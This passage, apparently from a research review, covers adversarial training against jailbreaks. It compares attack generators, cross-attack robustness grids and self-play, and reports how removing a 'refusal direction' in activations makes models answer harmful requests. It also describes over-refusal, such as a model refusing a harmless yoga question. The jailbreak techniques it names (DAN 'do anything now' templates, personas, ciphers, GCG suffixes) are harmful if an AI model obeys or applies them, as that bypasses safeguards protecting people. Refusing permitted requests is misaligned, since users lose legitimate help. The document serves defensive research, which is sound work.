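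On Zephyr, using paraphrases in a tenth of the training batches lowered the "at least one" rate from 75% to 22.5%. Using them in 20% to 100% of batches gave rates between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend, so including some paraphrases mattered much more than how many were used. MixAT also gave a low rate on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, at 7.5%, compared with 82.5% for embedding attacks and 100% for paraphrases.

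The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model, the "at least one" rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* goes further by training an attacker to look for new jailbreak strategies, starting with ideas that GPT-4o extracted from research papers, and training a defender to resist what the attacker finds. The first version of the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against a model with circuit breakers, and its attacks succeeded 57% of the time when transferred to a model trained with LAT.

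### Prompts generated from the harmful answer

Hu and colleagues' Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) starts from a harmful answer, whereas MixAT starts from a harmful request and rewords it. The team used LLaDA, a diffusion language model, to generate prompts for 100 HarmBench behaviours, each with a fixed affirmative answer. They then ran embedding attacks on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and trained the attacked model to refuse.

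Hu and colleagues' bound on the population risk favours realistic and varied prompts, and the generated prompts appear to be both. Their average cosine similarity to one another was 0.178, lower than for prompts from GCG or Best-of-N. Generated prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B were also much more likely than GCG or Best-of-N prompts to work on five other models, so they don't depend on quirks of a single model.

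The team tested the trained models on 100 requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. In the table, "Repeated request" means sending the unaltered request 1,000 times, and Inpainting is an existing attack that uses a diffusion model to generate prompts. All figures are success rates on Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
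| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Targeted LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

DAT is far ahead on the measure in the last column. It answered 46% of the harmless XSTest requests, the same share as the model trained on ordinary embedding attacks, so the improvement did not come from refusing more.

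However, almost all of the improvement is on Inpainting, the method DAT uses to generate its training prompts. Without Inpainting, the number of requests broken by at least one attack must be between the figure for the strongest remaining attack and the sum of the figures for all four. That range is 13 to 17 requests for embedding attacks, 8 to 18 for DAT and 4 to 10 for MixAT. On Llama, DAT was thus about level with the standard method against attacks it had not trained on, and possibly behind MixAT.

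DAT did better on Qwen2.5-14B. The "at least one" rate was 93% for the standard method (embedding attacks), 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. On the attacks other than Inpainting, the ranges were 14 to 34 requests for the standard method, 5 to 7 for MixAT and 5 to 8 for DAT, so DAT outperformed the standard method but not MixAT. The comparison with the standard method isn't entirely even, because the embedding attack ran for 40 steps in DAT's training on Qwen and 20 in the standard method's.

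Resistance to Inpainting is still useful. The test requests differed from the training requests, so the protection carried over to new ones. An attack that works on many models without adjustment is also a more realistic threat than a string tuned to one model. But this resistance is the same sort of evidence as R2D2's resistance to GCG, because the attack method had appeared in training. Hu and colleagues gave past-tense rewording and translation as motivation for DAT, but neither was among their five test attacks. When Chen and colleagues later tested DAT against the code disguise, it did little better than targeted LAT.

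MixAT's results show how much a defence's score depends on the choice of attacks. Dékány and colleagues reported that at least one attack broke their Llama model on 15% of requests. When Hu and colleagues tested the released version with five attacks, the figure was 77%. The increase came from Inpainting, which the earlier evaluation did not include. The other four attacks each succeeded on no more than 4% of requests. A new attack could raise DAT's 36% in the same way.

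### What the generated prompts contribute

Training on the generated prompts without embedding attacks left the model open to at least one attack on 88% of requests, the same rate as training on embedding attacks without the generated prompts. The first model was vulnerable to Best-of-N, which scrambles words and changes characters, while the second was vulnerable to Inpainting. Varied, fluent prompts therefore gave little protection against scrambled text, and the model needed both parts of DAT to resist both attacks.

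Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts for each behaviour. Going from one prompt to 16 lowered Inpainting's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed around 40%. They kept each behaviour's target answer and the number of training updates the same across models, so the experiment isolates the effect of prompt coverage fairly well. In the main results, the success rate was 32% for a model also trained on 16 prompts per behaviour, so differences of ten points between runs or settings are possible.

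The effectiveness of the prompts mattered as well as their variety. The team trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, adjusting the comparison so that both models were equally willing to answer harmless requests. The first resisted Inpainting on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted it on 46%, more than the model trained on the 16 least effective.

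How the filter defines an effective prompt matters for the argument about blind spots. In one place, the paper says the filter uses the probability that a prompt leads to the chosen harmful answer. In another, it says the filter uses the StrongREJECT score of the model's actual answer. Filtering by probability would favour prompts that lead to the chosen answer, while filtering by StrongREJECT score could also keep prompts that lead to a harmful play or piece of code. DAT would still train on the original target either way, but the prompts might naturally draw out other kinds of answer. Hu and colleagues did not measure how varied those answers were.

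### Tactics from real users

Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected jailbreak tactics from chatbot users, whereas paraphrasing strategies and diffusion prompts are designed by researchers. They searched two large collections of real conversations for prompts that a moderation system had flagged and that got harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to look for those tactics and new ones in all 16,854.

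The analysis of real users' prompts found 105,438 uses of a tactic, which a clustering program reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics. Examples include asking for a content warning before the harmful material, disguising harm as humour and blaming the model for not complying. The same analysis found 162 distinct tactics in prompts from PAIR, but it covered only 400 of those prompts, and larger samples naturally contain more tactics. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, at 6.3 for real users and 4.6 for PAIR.

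Some of these tactics partly determine what the answer looks like. One specifies the answer's opening sentence, and one of the sample prompts includes a request to fill in a data table. Collecting tactics can therefore widen the range of answers that attacks would produce, even though the team sorted only the prompts.

The WildTeaming attack gives a language model a harmful request and a random selection of tactics to combine. To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues calculated how often an attack method finds at least i different successful attacks on a request in 30 tries, and averaged this over i from 1 to 5:

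$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$$

A method that always finds one successful attack but never a second would score 20%. On the small open model Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN scored 19.4%, PAIR 59.5% and WildTeaming 88.1%. AutoDAN's ordinary success rate was 89.3%, so a developer looking only at that figure would miss that it kept finding essentially the same attack.

Jiang and colleagues used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompt-response pairs. Its four types of prompt are direct harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and versions of each disguised with two to seven tactics. Harmful prompts are paired with refusals, and harmless ones with normal answers. Training on this set is ordinary fine-tuning on fixed prompts, with no simulated attack on the model being trained and no harmful answers in the data.

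The team trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions plus different parts of the data. The middle three columns give attack success rates. DAN templates are human-written jailbreaks that tell the model it can "do anything now". The last column is the share of disguised harmless requests the model refused.

| Safety data | Direct requests | DAN templates | New WildTeaming attacks | Harmless requests refused |
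|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Direct and disguised, harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on either direct or disguised requests protected the model only partly against the other kind. It still complied with most disguised requests after training on direct ones, and with a fifth or more of direct requests after training on disguised ones. The very low success rates of new WildTeaming attacks are weaker evidence of broad protection, because WildTeaming also generated the training prompts. DAN templates are a better test because they come from a different source, and training on the full dataset reduced their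 success rate from 66% to 14%.

Surprisingly, when all the disguised prompts in training were harmful, their thousands of tactics protected the model against DAN templates no better than direct requests did. Adding harmless disguised prompts reduced the attacks' success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%. Jiang and colleagues included these prompts to prevent over-refusal, but they seem to have improved resistance to attack as well. If all the disguised prompts in training are harmful, a model can learn to refuse that style of writing, and the high refusal rate for harmless prompts suggests that it did. This shortcut is less useful against a different style of disguise. When some disguised prompts are harmless, the model has to distinguish them from harmful ones by what they ask for.

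The training sets may also have differed in size, since the full mixture took 50,000 examples of each type, but size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If each type kept its 50,000 examples, the set of all harmful prompts was as large as the set of all disguised prompts. Yet DAN templates succeeded 36.7% of the time after training on the harmful prompts and 16.0% after training on the disguised ones. Much of the benefit credited to a wide range of attacks may therefore come from pairing the attacks with harmless look-alikes.

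Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones improved the model considerably, but it took up to 60,000 for the model to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. Larger samples also contain more topics and more combinations of tactics, so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### Variety with the quantity held fixed

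In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safe responses to harmful prompts. They varied the prompts' wording, topics and jailbreak tactics one at a time to try to separate their effects. They counted an attack as successful only if a grading model gave the answer the maximum harm score of 5.

To test the effect of variety in wording, they compared three sets of 3,000 prompts: a random sample of their data, prompts chosen for their similarity to one another, and prompts rewritten in simpler vocabulary. Averaged over seven test sets, the attack success rate was 27% before fine-tuning, 19% after training on either of the repetitive sets, and 12% after training on the random sample. Both ways of reducing variety made the training less effective by the same amount, so it is less likely that some other property of the prompts caused the difference.

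Comparisons between existing datasets are less favourable to variety. Wu and colleagues trained on 3,000 prompts from each of several datasets, and used the same method to write safe responses for four of them. After training on ATTAQ, one of the least varied in wording and topic, attacks succeeded on 1% of HarmBench requests, compared with 9% after training on WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak did better than ATTAQ on prompts disguised with six jailbreak tactics (21% against 29%) and on SC-Safety, a set of Chinese test prompts (6% against 16%). A narrow dataset can therefore be enough for some direct requests but not for all of them.

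In the experiment on topics, the team trained one model on two categories of harm and another on all 14. Both became safer in general, so refusal carried over to new topics. The narrowly trained model did somewhat better on its own two categories and worse on the rest. As in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, spreading a fixed amount of training more widely slightly worsened results on the cases that the narrow training covered.

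To vary the tactics, the team made three training sets by disguising the same harmful requests in different ways. The first set put every request into the past tense. The second used ReNeLLM, an attack that paraphrases and restructures requests and adds misspellings. The third mixed six methods: past tense, ReNeLLM, ciphers, code, rare languages and personas. The table gives the success rates after training on each set.

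| Test | No fine-tuning | Past tense | ReNeLLM | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense requests | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Persona prompts | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| DAN templates | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV, a mixed collection | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

Training on past-tense prompts gave no protection against personas. The mixed set did best on every test, but it included personas, so its 9% on persona prompts reflects resistance to a familiar attack. On DAN templates and JailbreakV, its advantage over the narrower sets was only 5 to 10 percentage points. DAN templates are also partly familiar, since they give the model a persona.

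The result on past-tense requests is better evidence that variety helps. Past-tense attacks succeeded 3% of the time after training on the mixed set, compared with 12% after training on the set devoted to them, even though the mixed set contained fewer past-tense prompts.

However, this comparison has a confounding factor. In the mixed set, a disguised prompt replaced the original only if it had got past the defences of Llama-3.1-8B, and Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the single-method sets. In their attack tests against Llama-3-8B, the mixed prompts succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 27% to 42% for the six methods used separately. Wu and colleagues credit the combination of tactics, but each mixed prompt used only one method, so the filter probably accounts for much of the difference.

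Hu and colleagues found that training on effective prompts gave twice as much robustness as training on the same number of ineffective ones. The mixed set in *TRIDENT* may have done well because its prompts were more effective. Filtering all three sets for effectiveness would show how much of the mixed set's advantage comes from variety. Recording the harmful answers that each prompt obtained before training would also help, because ciphers, code and rare languages are likely to change the form of the answer as well as the prompt. The mixed set may therefore have been more varied in both.

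## Tests of one attacker's training data against other attackers

In the experiments so far, a defence's score depended heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. Cross-attack tests make that choice more systematic. Researchers take several attack generators, or attackers, and train a separate copy of the model, or defender, to refuse each one's prompts. They then run every attacker against every defender and record the success rates in a grid.

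If variety helps, a defender trained against a varied attacker should resist narrow attackers, while one trained against a narrow attacker should remain vulnerable to varied ones. Suppose a narrow attacker asks 3 questions equally often, and a varied attacker asks those 3 and 27 others equally often. If each defender refused only the questions it was trained on, the varied attacker would succeed on 90% of its attempts against the narrow attacker's defender, and the narrow attacker would never succeed against the varied attacker's defender. If refusal carried over fully to other questions, both rates would be zero. A large gap between the two rates therefore suggests that one attacker asks a wider range of questions and that refusal does not fully carry over to the additional questions.

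None of the attackers below uses a target completion, so any kind of harmful answer can earn the reward. The researchers compared the prompts but did not sort the answers by form, so their results are direct evidence about prompt coverage but only indirect evidence about behavioural coverage.

### Defenders trained on narrow attackers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest of these tests in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. Their two-stage attacker first uses a GFlowNet to collect successful prompts, then trains a fresh copy of the generator to imitate all of them equally. The team took 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers and had the small model Gemma-2B write refusals to them. They then trained six copies of Gemma as defenders, each on one attacker's prompts and the matching refusals. The defender trained on the two-stage attacker's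 prompts was the most robust against the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and none of the other five defenders could stop the two-stage attacker.

This matches the prediction, but the rival attackers were poor. The two-stage attacker succeeded on 85% of its attempts against the original Gemma. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%, but it used a single prompt. The curiosity method, which rewards novelty, never succeeded, so the defender trained on its prompts learned to refuse 1,024 prompts that had not worked. The test compared a varied and effective attacker with attackers that lacked at least one of these qualities, so it can't show which quality mattered.

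In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller test on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their attacker was a GFlowNet. After each round, they trained the attacked model to refuse the prompts found so far, so that old attacks no longer earned a reward, and restarted the attacker from scratch. They then trained a final attacker on the prompts from all the rounds. The extra steps added only 6% to the training time.

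The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models. Each row is a defender, and each column is an attacker.

| Defender's training prompts | Plain reinforcement learning | Curiosity | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Curiosity | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
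| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The results clearly match the prediction. The defender trained on Active Attacks stopped nearly all attacks, while Active Attacks still succeeded about half the time against the defenders trained on the two narrowest attackers.

The same figures also show that refusal learned from a very narrow set of questions can protect a model against quite different ones, though not reliably. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the published samples from the plain attacker are all questions about how to get into a secure network, while the GFlowNet's are all about how to find where someone lives. Training on the plain attacker's prompts still cut the GFlowNet's success rate on this model from 91% to 12%. On Gemma-3-4B, it fell less, from 98% to 58%.

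Yun and colleagues emphasise a result on the smallest model, where Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet's defender and the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against Active Attacks' defender. They describe this as a gain of more than 400 times. That ratio means little, because 0.07% is about two successes across three runs of 1,024 prompts each, and the 31.28% had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points between runs. The averages over four models are a better guide, and they still show a large gap.

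Part of that gap, however, comes from the method itself. The first round of Active Attacks is an ordinary GFlowNet attack on the original model, so the combined training data include the kind of prompts that a GFlowNet attack finds. Later rounds search for prompts that work on a model already trained to refuse those. The procedure therefore selects for attacks that a model trained only against a GFlowNet would fail to refuse. Its success shows that such attacks exist, but an independently designed attacker might find them less often.

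Results against a collapsed attacker can also depend on very few prompts, because a thousand near-copies may test little more than one prompt. On Gemma-3-4B, the GFlowNet's defender blocked an average of 66.67% of the curiosity method's attacks, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points. Three runs would produce exactly these figures if the defender blocked every attack in two of them and none in the third.

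### When more distinct attacks gave less protection

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, developed another attacker to reduce mode collapse. An ordinary GFlowNet has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts in order to turn each prompt's reward into a probability. A poor estimate can make training unstable. The new method compares prompts in pairs and minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} - \log\frac{r(x_1)}{r(x_2)}\right]^2$$

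where p is the probability that the attacker writes a prompt and r is its reward. The total cancels out of the ratio, so the attacker never needs to estimate it. The expression is zero for every pair exactly when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. The method ignores pairs with similar rewards, since the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to prompts that contain too much gibberish.

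The team attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B and counted distinct attacks by grouping similar successful prompts. The other attackers included Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model that the team used without retraining, and Rainbow Teaming, which uses an unmodified language model to fill a grid of topics and styles with attacks. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Attacker | Distinct attacks | Original model | GFlowNet's defender | Jailbreak-R1's defender | Rainbow Teaming's defender | Stable-GFlowNet's defender |
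|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (plain reinforcement learning) | 3 | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 4 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about equally often against the original model, but PPO found only 3 distinct attacks, while Stable-GFlowNet found 134. The results for the two GFlowNets are consistent with the argument for variety. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded in 22.5% of attempts against the model trained on the older GFlowNet's attacks, while the older GFlowNet succeeded once in 3,072 attempts against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's.

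Kwon and colleagues did not train a defender on PPO's three attacks, so their grid lacks the most informative test of narrow training. All four defenders also trained on two published collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and SafetyDataset. Training on those collections alone may have been enough to stop PPO. A defender trained only on them would have tested this.

The other two defenders are harder to reconcile with the idea that more distinct attacks give more protection. Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1 found more distinct attacks than the older GFlowNet, but their defenders did much worse against the new attacker. The number of harm types doesn't explain this either. By the judge's categories, Jailbreak-R1's attacks covered seven types, as many as Stable-GFlowNet's, while the older GFlowNet's covered four.

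The method behind the counts above can treat an isolated prompt as a distinct attack. Kwon and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, a clustering program that looks for dense groups of similar prompts, and it gave different results. The table compares both counts for one set of 1,024 prompts from each attacker, so the first method's counts differ slightly from the averages above.

| Source of training prompts | Successful prompts | Distinct attacks | HDBSCAN clusters | Stable-GFlowNet's success against the defender |
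|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 56.3% |
| GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 22.5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 0.8% |

Protection rises with the number of clusters, but it also rises with the number of successful prompts. The last defender had already seen its own attacker's prompts, which leaves three defenders for a fair comparison, and three items fall into any given order by chance one time in six. (Kwon and colleagues' main results give Rainbow Teaming a success rate of 66% on the original model, which does not fit with 38 successes in 1,024 attempts. The lower figure agrees better with its count of 33 distinct attacks.)

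Attack strength is one plausible reason for the ranking. Kwon and colleagues copied each weak attacker's successful prompts until there were about 900, to keep the training sets at a similar size. Each of Jailbreak-R1's 79 successful prompts would then appear about 11 times, and each of Rainbow Teaming's 38 about 24 times. The older GFlowNet supplied over 900 successful prompts. They closely resembled one another and used only about 78 different words, but the small differences between them may still have made the defender less likely to memorise exact wordings.

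Similarity between the attackers could also explain this result. Both GFlowNets started from the same small model, trained on the same harmful requests, attacked the same victim and used the same judge for rewards. The new attacker's prompts may therefore have resembled those used to train the older one's defender. Jailbreak-R1, by contrast, writes long scenarios, and Rainbow Teaming works from fixed topics and styles. The older GFlowNet's attacks were of only a few kinds, but they still succeeded 20% of the time against Jailbreak-R1's defender and 64% of the time against Rainbow Teaming's, which fits this explanation.

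Jailbreak-R1's attacks on the two GFlowNets' defenders largely avoid both problems, because the GFlowNets were about equally strong and neither is closely related to Jailbreak-R1. Jailbreak-R1's success rate fell from 7.4% on the original model to 3.0% on the older GFlowNet's defender and 0.6% on the new one's. This is the best evidence in the grid that varied training prompts protect against an unfamiliar attacker, though Jailbreak-R1 rarely succeeded even against the original model.

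The results are also limited evidence about stronger models because the victim is small. Qwen2.5-1.5B answers many blunt harmful questions, so an attacker can succeed without disguising them. When Kwon and colleagues tried Stable-GFlowNet's prompts on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate fell from 93% to about 15% on each.

Yun and colleagues partly addressed the question of model size by using prompts developed against Qwen2.5-1.5B to train models with up to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B blocked 67% of the combined attacks after training on the plain attacker's prompts, 71% after the GFlowNet's, 73% after those of an attacker that simply imitated published harmful requests, and 99% after those from Active Attacks. The advantage of Active Attacks thus persisted in a much larger model, although on Llama-3.1-8B the GFlowNet's prompts protected just as well. But all the test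 attacks also came from work on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a determined attacker would search for weaknesses in the larger model.

### Resistance or general refusal

A defender that refuses almost everything would do very well in any of these grids. Lee et al., Yun et al. and Kwon et al. all trained their defenders on refusals without adding harmless requests for the model to answer. They checked for side effects with general tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, and scores barely changed. Such tests can detect general damage to a model, but they don't show whether it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

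Some of the training prompts make over-refusal a serious concern. Active Attacks includes among its examples of successful attacks a question about the treatment of tetanus, a request for a US senator's phone number and a question about how to keep other people off one's own network. These prompts counted as attacks because the judge flagged the models' answers, but training a model to refuse them teaches it to over-refuse.

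More varied attacks could make this problem worse. A model trained to refuse one repeated question can learn that refusal as an exception, but a model trained to refuse questions on many topics, with no practice answering any, may learn to refuse in general. Training on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts without the harmless ones caused severe over-refusal. Some of the protection attributed to variety in these grids may also come from general refusal, and measuring over-refusal for every defender would show how much.

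### Attackers and defenders trained together

Some developers update the attacker and defender during the same training run. Whenever the defender learns to refuse an attack, the attacker stops getting rewarded for that attack, which should push it to look for others. Active Attacks does something similar in a few large steps.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both roles. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request. In the defender's role, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The defender gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it can't win by refusing everything. The team calls the method Self-RedTeam and bases it on a two-player game:

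$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\;\max_{\text{defender}}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$$

Here the score r is −1 if the answer y to prompt x is unsafe, and zero or more if it is safe. A plain refusal counts as safe.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the average score to −1, so the score at equilibrium would already have to be −1. But the defender could then raise the score to at least zero by always refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

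The theorem assumes that the attacker would switch to any prompt that worked better, but it does not require the attacker to use varied prompts at equilibrium. A real attacker explores only some of the possible prompts, so training can stabilise while the defender is still vulnerable to prompts the attacker never tries. Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a property of the equilibrium and do not guarantee that training will reach it.

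Training the attacker and defender together, known as self-play, kept the attacks more varied. GPT-4o sorted attacks using the 35 tactics that Jiang and colleagues had identified by hand in real users' prompts. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

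The table shows the defender's results after the team trained Qwen2.5-14B. The middle columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. "Fixed requests" means training the model only as the defender. The team also trained the last two versions on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of their answers.

| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN templates | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered |
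|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 95.6% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 96.8% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 97.1% |
| Fixed requests and conversations | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 96.9% |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.3% |

Self-play improved resistance without making the model refuse more harmless XSTest requests, which the cross-attack grids could not establish. However, its benefit on DAN templates disappeared once both versions trained on conversations. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of variety, because the fixed requests were all undisguised, while in self-play the attacker rewrote half of them. The defender may have improved simply because it saw disguised requests, whether or not they used many tactics. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by training another defender on prompts from the attacker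 that had collapsed onto one tactic.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train separate attacker and defender models with a method called AdvGame. They give each model its own objective because, they argue, the two have different goals that are not exact opposites. Both models learn from comparisons between pairs of outcomes instead of numerical scores.

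*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) also uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Its method, AdvGRPO, has the attacker write several prompts for each harmful request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacker first trains alone, because an untrained attacker is too easy for the defender to beat. The two models then take turns training, ten steps at a time.

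AdvGRPO's attackers became effective but repetitive. The larger single-turn attacker succeeded on about 79% of requests against GPT-4.1. In a separate study of variety, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two ways to keep its wording less predictable. One produced a few other frames, such as a documentary or a training course, but lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. The other changed very little. They conclude that the reward itself has to encourage new strategies, since unpredictable wording can still express the same idea.

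The reward may also have limited the kinds of answer the attacker drew out. A judge rates how well an answer matches the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), each from 0 to 10, and the attack reward is a(c + d)/200. A thriller scene with no usable detail would score low, while ordinary instructions with a line of plot added could score high. The reward therefore favoured using fiction in the prompt but did little to favour answers that were truly fictional. The study did not check what form the answers took.

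The next table compares defenders that all started as Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates. WildGuardTest is a collection of plain and disguised harmful requests.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN templates | WildGuardTest | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
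| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from Paulus and colleagues. Their Self-RedTeam figures differ sharply from those of its developers, Liu and colleagues, who report a success rate of 22.2% on DAN templates and say the model answered 96.0% of harmless XSTest requests. By the developers' figures, Self-RedTeam would perform slightly better than AdvGRPO on DAN templates.

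With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO lowered the attack success rate on WildGuardTest to 1.7%, but DAN templates still worked 24.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for AdvGame. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may be the reason, but they did not test this by training a defender with a more varied attacker. They report measurements of variety only for attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, not for the attackers that trained the defenders. Liu and colleagues' results show that an attacker can behave quite differently when its opponent keeps learning.

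DAN templates may not be especially far from AdvGRPO's training attacks. A thriller plot and a persona that can "do anything now" are both fictional frames, so one might expect refusal to carry over between them. Over-refusal does not clearly explain AdvGame's lower rate either, since AdvGame answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest but more of those in WildJailbreak, 94.4% compared with 88.8%.

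The attacker's strength also affects the results. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's initial training, the average success rate over three runs rose from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN templates and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one lowered the rate by about ten points on WildJailbreak but by less than two on DAN templates. A stronger attacker that used the same few framings might produce this pattern. However, the comparison used only one run of each attacker, and the success rate on DAN templates had a standard deviation of nearly six points between runs.

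## Studies of what jailbreaks do inside the model

How well refusal learned against one attack carries over to another may depend on what each attack does to the model's activations. If every jailbreak switches off the same internal mechanism, developers could train the model to resist that one change, and the variety of prompts and answers would matter little. If jailbreaks work through separate mechanisms, training against one may leave the others open. Researchers have published evidence for both views. Some studies measure activations, which can show that a jailbreak and an internal change occur together, while others edit activations, which can show that a change causes the model to refuse or comply.

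### The refusal direction

The case for one mechanism starts with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations h at the formatting tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At each layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

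$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

This gave many candidate directions for each model. The team kept the one that worked best on separate instructions in two tests, removal and addition:

$$\text{removal: } h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h) \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } h' = h + r$$

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Removal deletes the activation's component along r̂ at every layer and token. If the activation were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). Addition pushes the activation towards its average for harmful instructions, at one layer only.

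Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and barely changed most scores on general tests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

Refusal may not depend on this direction alone. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction permanently by editing the models' parameters. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of HarmBench requests, about as many as GCG obtained with a separate suffix for each request. The edited Llama-2-7B did so for 80% of requests without its standard system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) but only 23% with it. The system prompt therefore still produced refusals after the direction had been removed.

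To study how a jailbreak prompt works, the team appended a GCG suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The activation along the refusal direction fell to about its level for harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. With the GCG suffix, the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This analysis covers one suffix and one small model.

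### Different attacks with a common effect

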